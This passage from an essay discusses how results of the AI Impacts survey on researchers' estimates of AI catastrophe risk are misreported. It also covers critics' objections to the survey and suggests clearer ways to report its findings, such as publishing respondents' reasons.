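| Results for the other wordings | Thinking that one question settles what researchers believe |
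| Final sentence | Thinking that the survey measured the risk itself |

Some of these mistakes have already caused disputes. Tokson supports his case for regulation by writing that a majority of AI experts give extinction or its equivalent at least a 10 percent chance. In the 2023 survey, only a slim majority gave an answer that high, and only on the question about losing control of AI.

Scientific American reported two objections to the AI Impacts survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part and complained that some questions told respondents to assume machines would surpass humans at every task. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher, noted that AI Impacts had left out the leading conferences on AI and ethics. Stating the assumption and the venues would partly answer these objections by letting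 readers judge both points.

Dietterich also objected that nobody asks respondents to back up their predictions. AI Impacts already asks some respondents open-ended questions, so it could publish a random sample of reasons with the estimates. Readers could then see whether a typical estimate of 5 percent rests on an argument or a vague impression. This would partly meet Narayanan and Kapoor's demand for an explanation.

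Few newspapers will print a paragraph of statistics, and a single number tends to get most of the attention even when its source warns against relying on it. *'Dissolving' AI Risk* opens with its estimate of 1.6 percent and then explains that a diagram of the whole distribution would present the result better. But a headline can still report the main division among respondents: "About four in ten AI researchers surveyed see at least a 10 percent chance of an AI catastrophe; another four in ten say under 5 percent".
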